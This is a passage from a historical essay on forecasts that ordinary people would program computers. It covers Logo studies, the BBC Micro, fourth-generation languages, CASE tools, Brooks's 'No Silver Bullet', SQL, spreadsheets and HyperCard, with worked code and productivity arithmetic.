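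Papert gave no date for most of this, and his forecast about proficiency is nearly impossible to disprove because he qualified it with "under the right conditions". He said that schools were buying the wrong kind of computer, teaching the wrong languages and allowing too little access. He also drew a sharp distinction between what computers can do and "what society will choose to do with them". He estimated that giving a personal computer to every American child due to finish school in 2000 would cost about $1,000 per child over thirteen years, or about 5 percent of public spending on a child's schooling. Papert called it "a conservative premise" that the computers would be there. In 2000 American public schools still had roughly five pupils to a computer. Resnick and Brennan (2009), in *Reading responses for Week #2*, called his once radical idea that all children should have easy access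 to computers "totally mainstream".

### Did programming improve children's thinking?

According to Pea and Kurland, the two reasons schools most often gave for teaching programming were computer literacy and Papert's claim about thinking. The company that sold Logo estimated that 200,000 to 250,000 children were using it by late 1983 (Euchner, 1983, *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills*). The Lamplighter School in Dallas, a showcase for the language, refused to run a controlled study because it did not want to keep a comparison group away from the computers.

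Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, of the Bank Street College of Education in New York, ran controlled studies. They tested planning, since programmers have to break a job into parts and put the parts in order. In their first study, 32 pupils at a private school in Manhattan had to plan the shortest route around a classroom for someone doing six chores, such as watering plants and washing tables. Half the pupils were aged 8 or 9 and half were 11 or 12, and half of each age group were learning Logo. The Logo classes had six computers for 25 children. Over the year, the children averaged about 30 hours of programming, mostly on their own projects, as Papert recommended.

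The researchers scored each plan by how much longer its route was than the best one:

score = 100 − 100 × (length of route − length of best route) ÷ length of best route

If the best route is 50 metres, a route of 60 metres scores 80. (A score could pass 100 because of the way the researchers adjusted plans that left out a chore.) Each child could make several plans in a session, and the children did the task again four months later. These are the average scores for the last plan in each session, with the gain between sessions:

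| Group | Early in the year | Four months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 | 16.3 |
| Younger, no Logo | 46.8 | 67.4 | 20.6 |
| Older, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 | 11.1 |
| Older, no Logo | 80.5 | 100.0 | 19.5 |

Pea and Kurland found no statistically significant difference between the Logo pupils and the others, though with eight children in each group, only a very large difference would have reached significance. The Logo pupils had higher averages throughout, but their lead does not show that Logo helped, because they were already ahead in the first session and the others gained more after it. The researchers had also not chosen the Logo pupils at random, but had picked ones who spent a lot of time at the computer and seemed reflective and talkative.

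The second study, a year later, is better evidence. Pea and Kurland chose pupils at random from the Logo and non-Logo classes, and made the task more like programming. Each child gave a simulated robot commands, such as "pick up the sponge", and tried to finish a set of chores in as little time as possible. The computer rejected impossible commands, and half the children could watch the robot carry out their plan before they tried again. The test was given to 32 pupils who had been taught Logo for about six months and 32 who had not. The best possible time was 900 seconds. On their third attempt the Logo pupils averaged 1,162 seconds and the others 1,135, while a group of adults who had never programmed averaged 979.

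The Logo pupils were therefore slightly slower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 percent range from about 100 seconds slower to about 45 seconds faster. Any real benefit on this task was probably small. They were also no more likely than the other pupils to check their plans or improve them bit by bit, the way a programmer debugs a program.

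One possible reason is that the children had not learned much programming. In related Bank Street research that Euchner described, 50 pupils who had spent 25 to 29 hours on Logo took a test on what given commands would do. They averaged 34 out of 100, and only three scored above 75. Some of the best programmers in each class could not explain instructions they had used in their own programs.

Older students with more teaching did little better. *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) followed 15 students at a large city high school through a second year of programming. They had an excellent teacher, met for forty minutes every school day, and studied six languages. The researchers compared them with 13 students who had stopped after one year and 16 who had never programmed. Many of the second-year students still had only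 a "rudimentary understanding" of programming, and their experience did not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Studying six languages in one year may have contributed, since three of them got only three weeks each.

Papert had objected to such tests before anyone ran them. He had loved gears as a small child and believed they later helped him understand algebra. He wrote that a test given before and after he first encountered them would have missed the effect. He may have been right, but a benefit that takes decades to appear could hardly justify a place in the school timetable, and Papert had no comparison group of children without gears.

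Later research was more favorable to programming. *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer, 2021) reviewed analyses that pool results from many studies. A 1991 analysis of 65 studies found that pupils who programmed gained 0.41 standard deviations more in thinking skills than those who did not, which would put the average programmer ahead of about 66 percent of the comparison group. A 2019 analysis of 105 studies found a gain of 0.47 standard deviations in skills other than coding. The effects tend to be smaller in the most careful experiments, which assign pupils at random and give the comparison group some other activity.

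Pea and Kurland thought it plausible that programming could improve thinking if teachers showed pupils how to apply its methods elsewhere, but they rejected Papert's stronger prediction that it would do so through children's own exploration. The later evidence moderately supports the weaker claim and gives little support to Papert's.

### The BBC Micro

Britain tried to reach adults as well as schoolchildren. The BBC commissioned a home computer, the BBC Micro, from a small Cambridge company called Acorn to accompany a television series about computing that began in January 1982. Viewers could try at home what they saw on the programme, and a course book taught them BASIC. The government paid half the cost of computers for schools, and most British schools eventually had a BBC Micro.

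The BBC expected to sell about 12,000 BBC Micros, but Acorn eventually sold around 1.5 million. The project put computers in front of far more people than its planners had hoped. Sales figures don't show whether it made Britain a nation of programmers, because a family could buy the machine for the children's education and use it mainly for games. Two Cambridge undergraduates wrote one of the most famous games, the space-trading game *Elite*, but far more owners bought software than wrote any good enough to sell.

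### Sales forecasts, the slump, and two famous underestimates

In the United States, manufacturers made the opposite mistake and overestimated sales. In June 1983 the toy company Coleco predicted that it would sell 500,000 of its new Adam computers by Christmas. It shipped fewer than 100,000, many of them faulty. Production problems explain much of the shortfall, but home computers that worked were failing too. Texas Instruments left the home-computer market in October 1983 after heavy losses in a price war, and IBM stopped making its home model, the PCjr, in March 1985.

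Household ownership kept growing through the slump, though slowly. According to the US Census Bureau, 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, 15 percent in 1989, 23 percent in 1993 and 51 percent in 2000. In 1992, the deadline for Kemeny's "mini university" in every home, more than three-quarters of American homes had no computer. Computers reached half of American homes more than fifteen years after the 1983 boom, which had persuaded many people that home computers would soon be as ordinary as televisions.

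Collections of bad predictions usually feature one that underestimated home computers. Ken Olsen, the head of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, supposedly said in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home. The evidence for this is thin. Shapiro (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, a post to a mailing list on American English, looked for a record from around 1977 and found none. A contributor to the same discussion traced the line's popularity to a 1984 book of experts' mistakes. David Ahl, a former Digital employee who founded the magazine *Creative Computing*, had given the line to the book's compilers in 1982.

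Accounts of what Olsen meant also differ. Snopes, the fact-checking site, treats the remark as real but misleading out of context, because people now have a different idea of what a home computer is. The Centre for Computing History says Olsen wanted his staff to concentrate on large machines. If so, the remark was a business instruction rather than a forecast. The line is too doubtful to score, and even if genuine, it would be about owning computers rather than programming them.

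Bill Gates's underestimate of the internet is better documented. In *The Road Ahead*, published in November 1995, the head of Microsoft wrote mostly about a future "information highway" and treated the internet as its forerunner. The internet grew so quickly that he substantially rewrote the book for its second edition a year later. Yet he had already told his managers, in a May 1995 memo, that the internet was crucial to every part of their business. He also predicted in the book a "wallet PC", a pocket device much like a smartphone that would hold money, tickets, messages and photographs. Gates foresaw much of what people would do with computers and networks, but was slow to see which network they would use. Like the remark attributed to Olsen, his error shows that forecasters can underestimate adoption, but it does not support the predictions that everyone would program.

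### Using a computer without programming it

By 1995 the typical new owner of a computer no longer needed to see a programming language. The first cause was ready-made software. On an early home computer, an owner who had loaded a BASIC game could often type LIST to read the program and then change a line. Commercial software increasingly came as machine instructions, which ran faster but which hardly any owner could read. As shops stocked more software, people also had less reason to write their own, since few would spend months on a word processor when they could buy a better one that afternoon.

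Graphical interfaces, in which people point at pictures and menus with a mouse, then replaced the prompt. At a BASIC prompt, people run programs with a command from the same language they use to write them. Anyone who can type PRINT 2+2 can begin a program by putting a line number in front of it. A menu offers only the actions its designers chose, and using it does not teach people how to add new ones. But graphical interfaces made computers usable by millions of people who would never have learned the commands, much as Ware had hoped in 1965.

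Apple's Macintosh, which brought the graphical interface to a wide public in 1984, did not come with BASIC, and owners had to buy it separately. BASIC lasted longer on IBM-compatible computers. Microsoft supplied a version with MS-DOS and replaced it in 1991 with a more modern one called QBasic. The Windows 95 installation disc still included QBasic, but in a folder of old MS-DOS programs that the standard installation did not copy to the computer. Windows 2000 and Windows XP left it out.

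## Tools sold as a replacement for programmers, 1980–1995

Around 1980, large organisations did not have enough programmers. A sales manager who wanted a new report had to ask the data processing department, which ran the company's computers, and then wait. The industry called this queue the "Application Backlog", according to *98% of Developers can't program a computer* (2026), a software veteran's recollection of the period. The newsletter EDP Analyzer, in *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), reported that users got their systems "months, or even years" after asking for them, and that the wait was growing. The shortage had also sharply increased programmers' salaries and turnover. The British consultancy Butler Cox (1979) had already warned that hiring more programmers would not be enough, and that each would have to produce far more.

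Managers outside the computer department wanted more software too. Alloway and Quillard surveyed more than 500 of them for *User Managers' Systems Needs* (1983) and found overwhelming demand. In a 1984 survey of people who ran computer departments, 92.5 percent put software development and quality among their ten most important issues.

A backlog in years is the work waiting divided by the work finished in a year. If a department has 60 requests of equal size waiting and finishes 20 a year, its backlog is three years. A tool that tripled its output would cut the wait to one year, unless faster service attracted more requests. According to EDP Analyzer, this could easily happen, because users might decide that "the more you get, the more you want".

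### Martin's argument

The consultant James Martin offered the best-known solution in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982, though some references give 1981). Martin wrote in the preface that development work had hardly changed for 20 years, but "now a new wave is crashing in". He argued that people who needed an application should be able to create it themselves, using languages in which they described the result they wanted.

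*Fourth Generation Programming Languages* (Jacobson, 1986) quotes Martin as writing in 1985 that productivity in application development "must increase by two orders of magnitude over the next ten years". That is a hundredfold gain, or about 58 percent a year. Martin was stating a requirement, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. But the requirement was also wrong. Thousands of firms could buy the same accounting package, so computing power could grow a hundredfold without every firm needing a hundred times as much custom programming.

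Martin came closer to a forecast when he compared programmers to telephone operators. In the summary by Clarke (1991), an information systems researcher, the telephone system had needed operators for only 50 to 80 years, so programmers would be temporary too. If programming began as an occupation around 1950, the comparison implies that it would end between 2000 and 2030. Clarke objected that the telephone network had always done essentially one fairly simple job, while application software did an enormous variety of jobs and kept getting more complex.

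Martin's title also overstated his argument. Jacobson, who drew heavily on him, expected business consultants and systems analysts to create applications alongside end users. Systems analysts work out what a computer system should do, so some of the work would only have moved from one kind of computer professional to another.

### How a fourth-generation language works

A fourth-generation language, or 4GL, is a tool in which the user states the wanted report or screen and the system produces the procedure. The first three generations were machine code, assembly languages (which replace its numbers with short words) and languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL. One of the best-known 4GLs was FOCUS. Its manual, Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, explains the idea with a report of salaries by department. A request for the total in each department takes four lines:

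```
TABLE FILE EMPLOYEE
SUM SALARY
BY DEPARTMENT
END
```

If the file lists two people in Sales earning $20,000 and $25,000, and one in Support earning $18,000, the report shows $45,000 for Sales and $18,000 for Support.

A COBOL programmer had to write out every step. This is the procedure for the same report, slightly simplified. It works only if the file is already sorted by department, and a full program would also need many lines to describe the files.

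```
    OPEN INPUT EMPLOYEE-FILE OUTPUT REPORT-FILE.
    PERFORM READ-NEXT.
    MOVE DEPARTMENT TO CURRENT-DEPT.
    MOVE ZERO TO DEPT-TOTAL.
    PERFORM ADD-ONE UNTIL END-FLAG = "Y".
    PERFORM PRINT-DEPT.
    CLOSE EMPLOYEE-FILE REPORT-FILE.
    STOP RUN.
ADD-ONE.
    IF DEPARTMENT NOT = CURRENT-DEPT
        PERFORM PRINT-DEPT
        MOVE DEPARTMENT TO CURRENT-DEPT
        MOVE ZERO TO DEPT-TOTAL.
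    ADD SALARY TO DEPT-TOTAL.
    PERFORM READ-NEXT.
READ-NEXT.
    READ EMPLOYEE-FILE AT END MOVE "Y" TO END-FLAG.
PRINT-DEPT.
    MOVE CURRENT-DEPT TO DEPT-OUT.
    MOVE DEPT-TOTAL TO TOTAL-OUT.
    WRITE REPORT-LINE.
```

The program reads one employee's record at a time and adds the salary to a running total. When the department changes, it prints the total and starts again from zero. It has to print once more after the last employee, because no new department follows. If the programmer forgot that line, the report would omit the last department, Support, and no error message would appear. The makers of FOCUS had already solved this problem for its users.

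Nicholas Rawlings, who taught the rival 4GL NOMAD, recalled a test problem Martin once gave him: raise pay by 6 percent for every engineer whose job ratings averaged 7 or better. Martin's COBOL solution ran to a dozen pages, while Rawlings needed one statement. Rawlings said Martin dropped the comparison because nobody would have believed it.

Stating the result was not always easier than writing the steps, however. *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language* (Welty and Stemple, 1981) reports two experiments in which people wrote database queries in one of two languages, which differed mainly in whether users wrote the steps or stated the result. People did better on complex queries with the procedural language, in which they wrote the steps.

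### The first users

EDP Analyzer found end users who were already programming in 1981. At Scholastic, an educational publisher, the vice-president for market research used NOMAD to set up a system for analysing sales calls. The sales manager asked for changes to the first reports, and within a week the sales department had reports it could use. The vice-president thought conventional programming would probably have taken months. At a society of corporate secretaries with 13 employees, the administrator of member services set up the membership files himself. Dart Industries, a holding company, taught FOCUS to about 25 people in a course of three mornings and an afternoon.

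All of this was end-user programming, but some of these end users started with an advantage. Scholastic's vice-president had once run the company's data processing, and Dart had begun with people who already had experience of computers. Dart's users also had three in-house consultants and 20 standard report programs to run. Even so, the newsletter predicted that end-user programming "promises just too many benefits not to catch on", and listed secretaries and librarians among the likely programmers. It gave no date or numbers, so the prediction can be judged only on its direction, which was right. The follow-up issue, EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981), described companies where some employees outside data processing programmed as part of their daily work.

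### How much faster were the new tools?

Martin wrote that nobody should call a language fourth-generation unless its users got results in a tenth of the time they needed with COBOL. Marketing departments adopted this remark as a definition. Martin also reported gains as high as 80 to 1 on simple business applications, though 10 to 1 was more typical.

Clarke called the tenfold figure "very optimistic". Citing Harel and McLean's *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity* (1985) and other studies, he wrote that such gains applied only to constructing the program, not to deciding what it should do. He added that they were possible only for very simple procedures, and only in comparison with a very naive developer.

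Harel and McLean had found in an earlier paper that an application took less code in a 4GL than in COBOL but used more of the computer's resources when it ran, according to Fisher's *A Functional Model for Fourth Generation Languages* (1986), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards. Fisher also doubted that the amount of code was a good measure of productivity. Short code could still be very hard to maintain, and there was no agreed standard for comparing the time, money and errors that different tools involved. Counting code also misses gains like the one at Scholastic, where the sales manager worked out what he wanted by looking at reports instead of writing a specification.

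Complex applications were a further problem. Fisher explained that a 4GL is easy to use because it hides details, but an unusual application may depend on those details. A 4GL saves work up to some level of complexity, beyond which it is usually easier to write the application in an older language. A business might not discover this until it had built most of a system. The New Jersey Division of Motor Vehicles discovered a problem even later, after it began using a system in 1985 that the accounting firm Price Waterhouse had written in a 4GL called IDEAL. The system ran so slowly that the division fell behind with its records, and programmers had to rewrite the busiest parts in COBOL.

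Buyers also had trouble knowing what they were buying. The market research firm INPUT (1985) quoted a critic who complained that, without a proper definition, "any vendor can claim" to support a fourth-generation language (4GL). Martin admitted that sellers had oversold some of these languages for complex systems. INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called the claims "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. INPUT's *Market Analysis*, another report on 4GLs, still forecast growth of 32 percent a year for the rest of the decade, enough to quadruple the market in five years. Many of the buyers were data processing departments, so a growing market for 4GLs did not mean that programmers were becoming unnecessary.

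### The Last One

In February 1981 the British magazine *Personal Computer World* introduced The Last One as a program that might be the last ever written by a human. David James, a bankrupt former millionaire who had taken a three-day course in BASIC, wrote it with backing from a tyre dealer, Scotty Bambury. In *The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) told readers that ordinary people could now put their ideas on a computer without hiring experts or learning to program.

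The Last One was a program generator. The user described the files and then built a flowchart by choosing steps from menus, such as reading a record or jumping to another step. The system asked for missing details, such as which field to search or what sum to do, and then produced a program in BASIC. *Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981) reports that it generated 100 lines of "bug-free" code in about five minutes. If the user changed the layout of a file, the system regenerated every program that used the file.

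The code The Last One produced was free of bugs only in the sense that it did what the user's flowchart specified. If the program did the wrong thing, Tebbutt wrote, there must be a logic fault in the user's design. Even to sort a list of names for Christmas cards, the user had to set up a loop that read each name, wrote it out and went back for the next, with a jump out of the loop at the end of the file. Users didn't have to learn the vocabulary of BASIC, but they still had to think in steps, unlike a FOCUS user asking for a report. Tebbutt recognised that The Last One suited system designers and programmers best, and that other people would first have to become more disciplined.

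The prediction in The Last One's name was wrong, because people went on writing programs by hand. Few now remember the product. Tebbutt's forecast about jobs was more accurate. He expected program generators to bring so many new users to computing that data processing professionals would have better prospects. Their prospects did improve, though The Last One contributed little to this.

### CASE and code from diagrams

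Large organisations tried diagrams as well. In the mid-1970s the consultant Edward Yourdon helped develop structured methods, a way of planning a large system by drawing its parts and the data that passed between them. Programmers then wrote each part in an ordinary programming language. Computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, moved the drawings onto a screen, and later tools generated code from them.

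Suppose a diagram has a box for customers and a box for orders, joined by a line showing that one customer can have many orders. From this diagram, a CASE tool can create two database tables, put a customer number in every order, and produce screens for entering both. If the diagram also has a circle labeled "check credit", the tool can generate a place in the program for the check. It cannot generate the check itself until someone specifies how much each customer may owe, how late a payment may be, and who can make exceptions, in a notation as exact as a programming language.

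Rosenblatt (1997), in *Death march author Ed Yourdon admits he was wrong*, blamed the poor sales of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools partly on timing. The early tools were very expensive, took weeks to learn and could only draw diagrams. When tools that generated code arrived in the mid to late 1980s, programmers were moving to object-oriented languages, which organise a program differently from the diagrams. CASE never spread far beyond large software companies, defence contractors and very large industrial companies. In the early 1990s a template for a $200 drawing program could do much of what the diagram-only tools did, and the market for those tools collapsed.

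Rosenblatt also rejected the assumption behind the most ambitious versions, that a team could record everything users wanted and then turn the record into flawless code. He wrote that users rarely know exactly what they want and are likely to change their minds during the project. Butler Cox (1990) found that its clients had become wary. Sellers had told them that earlier tools would remove the need for programmers, and they feared the new claims would also prove false.

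### Fred Brooks and the missing silver bullet

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" why he expected such claims to keep failing. The essay divides the difficulty of software into accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools and notations people happen to have, and essential difficulty, which lies in working out precisely what the software should do and how its parts should fit together.

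The salary report has both kinds of difficulty. Remembering to print the last department is an accidental difficulty, and FOCUS removes it. But suppose that one employee moved from Sales to Support in June. FOCUS can add up the salaries with hers counted under Sales, under Support or split equally between them, but someone has to decide which is right, and the answer may be different for the tax office and the sales manager.

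Brooks named four sources of essential difficulty. Software is complex, because a large program has many different parts that affect one another. It has to conform to laws, habits and other systems that nobody designed to be consistent. People keep changing it, partly because successful software gives them ideas for new uses. It is also invisible, and no single diagram can represent it as a floor plan represents a building. The last point counted against CASE. Brooks was also sceptical of "automatic programming", and agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that the phrase had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

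Brooks argued that earlier advances such as FORTRAN and time-sharing had brought large gains by removing accidental difficulties, which had once taken up most of the work. Because fewer of these difficulties remained, he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

The arithmetic is simple. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of a project and a tool makes that part *s* times as fast, then

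output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a* ÷ *s*)

If 50 days of a 100-day project are accidental work, a tool that does that work ten times as fast cuts it to 5 days. The project then takes 55 days, and the team can do about 1.8 times as many projects. If the tool removes the accidental work altogether, the project still takes 50 days, so output only doubles.

| Accidental share of the work | Tool does that part 10 times as fast | Tool removes that part entirely |
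|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times the output | 1.4 times the output |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

A tenfold gain requires eliminating 90 percent of the work on a project, so a tool that removes only accidental work can achieve it only where accidental work makes up at least that share. Martin's figures and Clarke's could both be right because this share varies between projects. Nearly all the work on a simple report may be accidental, since the user already knows what to ask for, but accidental work is a much smaller part of building a large system.

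Brooks expected that several improvements together, pursued with discipline, could bring a tenfold gain in output. Four that each multiplied output by 1.8 would be enough. He recommended buying ready-made software where possible, building prototypes to find out what users wanted, growing systems gradually and training great designers. He also advised organisations to give ordinary office workers personal computers with good general-purpose programs, such as spreadsheets, and let them use these as they saw fit.

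The software designer Brad Cox replied in 1990 that there was a silver bullet. If programmers could buy standard parts and plug them together, they would not have to design those parts, which would reduce essential work too. Brooks agreed that reuse addressed the essential work. Cox was right about the direction, but the change took more than a decade. *98% of Developers can't program a computer* says that by the 2010s "no one was writing applications from scratch", and describes development as mostly wiring together other people's libraries. Programmers used the parts to build larger systems, and somebody still had to decide what each system should do.

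In 1992 the computer scientist David Harel (a different Harel from the one who compared COBOL with a 4GL) argued that Brooks was too gloomy. He imagined someone writing the same essay in 1952, just before decades of enormous progress, and thought that better ways of modelling systems could help with the essential part. Brooks answered in 1995 that the argument would have been false in 1952, when accidental difficulties dominated. He put accidental work by 1995 at about half the total or less, and noted that none of his critics had claimed it was nine-tenths. His reply is reasonable, but his whole argument depends on that share, which nobody had measured.

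Unlike most predictions about programming, his forecast specified a deadline and the size of the gain. There was no agreed measure of productivity, so it can't be judged exactly. Still, no one had demonstrated a tenfold gain from a single development across software work in general by 1996, so the forecast should count as correct. Sellers continued to make such claims. *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009) describes an advertisement for another tool said to let business analysts build applications ten times as fast, without programmers. Whether AI can take over some of the essential work is a question for the 2020s.

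### Yourdon's dodo

In 1992 Yourdon predicted that American programmers would die out because of cheaper programmers abroad, just as Japanese competition had put American car workers out of work. He foresaw "massive unemployment" by the end of the decade, but expressly denied that new computers or users writing their own programs would cause it, so his forecast was not about tools, though it is easily read that way. Mander (2001) quotes the passage in *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, an article that borrows the title of Yourdon's book.

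Mander found that employers in the late 1990s faced "considerable shortages" of programmers instead. Some of the demand came from firms hurrying to fix the year 2000 problem in old programs that stored only the last two digits of the year, but the shortage continued after that work was over. The forecast is still wrong under the 30 percent rule, which would extend the deadline only to 2002, because there was no mass unemployment among American programmers by then either.

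To his credit, Yourdon reviewed his own forecast four years later, in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer* (1996). According to Rosenblatt, he had assumed that programming would become routine work in large, tightly managed projects that companies could send wherever wages were lowest. He now saw that small teams with faster tools and freedom to choose their own methods were doing better, and that customers were happy to buy "good enough" software instead of waiting for perfection. He also admitted that he had been wrong to think programmers did not need to communicate well with the people they worked for, an assumption which Rosenblatt fairly noted had never been true.

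Yourdon began to worry about foreign competition again once the boom was over. Datamation linked his next book on the subject, *Outsource*, to the programming jobs that had since left the country. Foreign competitors did take programming work, but far more slowly, and far less of it, than he had predicted.

### SQL survived

The most successful survivor of the period is SQL, a language for asking questions of a database. IBM researchers designed it in the 1970s, and it became an American standard in 1986. In SQL the salary report looks like this:

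```
SELECT department, SUM(salary)
FROM employee
GROUP BY department;
```

As in FOCUS, the user states which totals to produce, and the database system works out how to find the records, group them and add them up. It can choose a faster method when the file grows, without any change to the request.

In 1991 Clarke thought that the kind of database SQL works with might dominate "temporarily" during the 1990s. Such databases were still the standard way to store business records 35 years later, so this forecast about a programming tool was, unusually, too cautious. SQL's designers introduced the language in 1974 hoping that accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners would learn it. Some office workers did, but its main users became professional programmers, who put SQL requests inside the programs they write for other people.

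## Spreadsheets, HyperCard and Visual Basic: what users did program

The accountants and engineers whom SQL's designers had hoped to reach did start programming, but with spreadsheets. In October 1979 a small publisher called Personal Software began selling VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, for $99.50. Dan Bricklin had thought of it the year before at Harvard Business School, where students worked through business cases with pocket calculators, and his friend Bob Frankston programmed it.

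### What people expected of VisiCalc

Computer makers of the late 1970s expected their customers to program. According to *The Useful Personal Computer* (2025), a history of the early machines, Apple assumed in its first advertisement for the Apple II that buyers were able and willing to program.

Frankston disagreed that everyone should learn a programming language. In a 1979 conference paper, excerpted in the *VisiCalc* entry of HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, he wrote that few people would be able or willing to write BASIC programs for simple jobs, and that getting everyone to learn BASIC "is not the answer". There were also too few programmers to write a package for every purpose. He wanted tools that worked at the level at which users already thought about their problems, and the one he was building, VisiCalc, let them make their own software.

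Ben Rosen, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, saw VisiCalc before its release. *VISICORP 1978-1984* (Rumelt, 2003), a business-school case study, quotes his report that within minutes "people who have never used a computer are writing and using programs". Rosen added that VisiCalc might be the software tail that wagged the personal computer dog. He gave no dates or numbers, but he was right about the direction. Customers were soon buying an Apple II just to run VisiCalc, and Personal Software had sold 100,000 copies by the spring of 1981. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak recalled that the company had been counting on home hobbyists, but then found that about 90 percent of its machines seemed to be going to small businesses.

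Other people saw little value in VisiCalc. A Harvard faculty member warned Bricklin that large shared computers already had plenty of financial modelling programs. Bricklin and Frankston (1984) recalled in *Visicalc'79* that about 30 people, most of them friends and relatives, came to Frankston's conference talk. The published proceedings omitted his paper.

The earlier forecasters of end-user programming did not foresee the spreadsheet. Kemeny, Luehrmann and Papert all expected people to write in a programming language. Ware came closest to anticipating it, with his idea of languages suited to each user. Luehrmann later blamed the spreadsheet VisiCalc for pushing programming out of schools, yet adults probably wrote more programs in spreadsheets than they ever did in BASIC.

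### How a spreadsheet works as a program

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each with a column letter and a row number. A cell can hold a number, some text, or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. This household budget uses four cells, in modern notation:

| Cell | Meaning | What the user types | What the cell shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Monthly income | 2400 | 2,400 |
| B2 | Rent | 900 | 900 |
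| B3 | Left after rent | =B1-B2 | 1,500 |
| B4 | Left per day | =B3/30 | 50 |

B3 depends on B1 and B2, and B4 depends on B3. If the rent goes up to 960, the user types the new figure into B2. The spreadsheet program then recalculates B3 as 1,440, followed by B4 as 48. The user never has to specify the order. The budget passes Ko and colleagues' test for a program, since it will work on next year's rent as well as this year's.

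The order of calculation still matters inside the machine. VisiCalc went through the cells row by row or column by column instead of following the dependencies, because tracking them would have used too much of the Apple II's memory. Suppose the user had put the daily amount at the top of the column, above the cells it depends on. After the rent increase, VisiCalc would have calculated the daily amount first, from the old 1,500, and kept showing 50 until the next recalculation. Frankston thought that most spreadsheets were simple enough for this to do little harm, and that users would usually notice. Later spreadsheet programs followed the dependencies, and their makers advertised this.

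### Why people who avoided programming wrote formulas

Bonnie Nardi and James Miller, researchers at Hewlett-Packard, interviewed 11 spreadsheet users in their offices and homes. Their paper, *The spreadsheet interface* (1990), describes most non-programmers as accountants or scientists who have calculations to do and no particular interest in computers, rather than "under-skilled programmers" waiting for an easier course. Such people will put up with a few hours of learning if it gets them something useful, as a spreadsheet did.

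Several features of spreadsheets made this possible. The data are always on the screen, whereas in most languages variables hold them out of sight. Users see the effect of a change immediately, while they still remember what they typed. They do not have to write a separate program text and then run it, because each formula belongs to the cell where its result appears.

The formulas are also close to the user's own task. `SUM(C1:C8)` adds up eight cells, while a BASIC programmer would write a loop, a counter and a running total to do the same. Most participants in the study used fewer than ten such functions. One of them, an accountant with five years' experience, had never learned how to repeat an operation over a range of cells. This gap would have stopped her in an ordinary programming language, but she used spreadsheets successfully and planned to learn the technique eventually. When Nardi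 and Miller asked about the disadvantages of spreadsheets, nobody complained about the formula language.

Their most revealing case is a manager they call Jeremy, who had to prepare business plans for joint ventures abroad. He could have asked a programmer, but he built the spreadsheets himself because he didn't yet know which variables mattered, and he found out by building them. Several times he thought he had finished, looked at the result and saw that he had forgotten something. Fred Brooks called this kind of difficulty essential, and a programmer could not have handled it for Jeremy, who had no specification to give.

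The study covered only eleven people, found through acquaintances. All were active users, so it cannot show how many others tried a spreadsheet and gave up. Miller also had doubts at the time. In a later note on *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, the journal version of the research, he thanks Nardi for tolerating his complaints that "it's only one subject!"

### The colleague who knows more

Nardi and Miller first thought of the spreadsheet as a program for one person, but changed their minds when they noticed how often people said "we" built it. Their second paper on the interviews, *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development* (1990), reported that most of the office spreadsheets they came across were the work of more than one person.

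Betty, the finance chief of a company with eight employees, built her own spreadsheets, including the formulas and the layout. Buzz, a professional programmer at the company, added a graph or a complicated formula when she needed one. Louis, a semi-retired engineer in his seventies who had never used a computer, avoided the manual and learned from his son. Nardi and Miller also found "local developers", whose skills fell between Betty's and Buzz's. They were ordinary employees who had become good at spreadsheets, read manuals willingly and helped everyone else.

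In a data processing department, the user explained what was wanted and the programmer built it. Spreadsheet users built most of it themselves but still needed programmers for small pieces. Dart Industries had employed consultants to help its FOCUS users, while spreadsheet users could usually get help from a colleague a few desks away, at no extra cost.

Nardi developed these findings in her 1993 book *A Small Matter of Programming*, where she argues that people will program when the language fits their task, often with help from a more skilled colleague. Ko and colleagues credit her with popularizing the phrase "end-user programming". Later researchers also call such colleagues "gardeners", according to *A Study of Help Requested Online by Spreadsheet Users*.

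Peter Jennings, a co-founder of Personal Software, says in Benlo Park's *VisiCalc 1979* that people who write spreadsheet formulas seldom call it programming, but are programming every time they type one. That seems right, but Withington (2014) takes the idea too far in *A Billion Programmers*. He counts people who make elaborate word-processor documents, and thinks that even complex YouTube posts are software development in a sense. That standard would make the old predictions true even if nobody had calculated anything. Sales are also an unreliable measure of how many people programmed. Nardi and Miller cite about five million spreadsheet programs sold between 1986 and the end of the decade, but buyers didn't have to write formulas, and Louis also used his copy as a word processor.

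### HyperCard

Apple released HyperCard in August 1987 and gave it away with every new Macintosh. Its creator, Bill Atkinson, wanted to close the gap between the "priesthood of programmers" and the "Macintosh mouse clickers", as 100 Ideas that Changed the Web's *A programming tool for the rest of us* reports. A HyperCard document was a stack of cards that could hold text, pictures and buttons. A teacher could make one card for each British tree and link them with buttons, using only the mouse. For anything more, the user wrote a short script in HyperCard's own language, HyperTalk. This one belongs to a button on an order form:

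```
on mouseUp
  put field "Price" * field "Quantity" into field "Total"
end mouseUp
```

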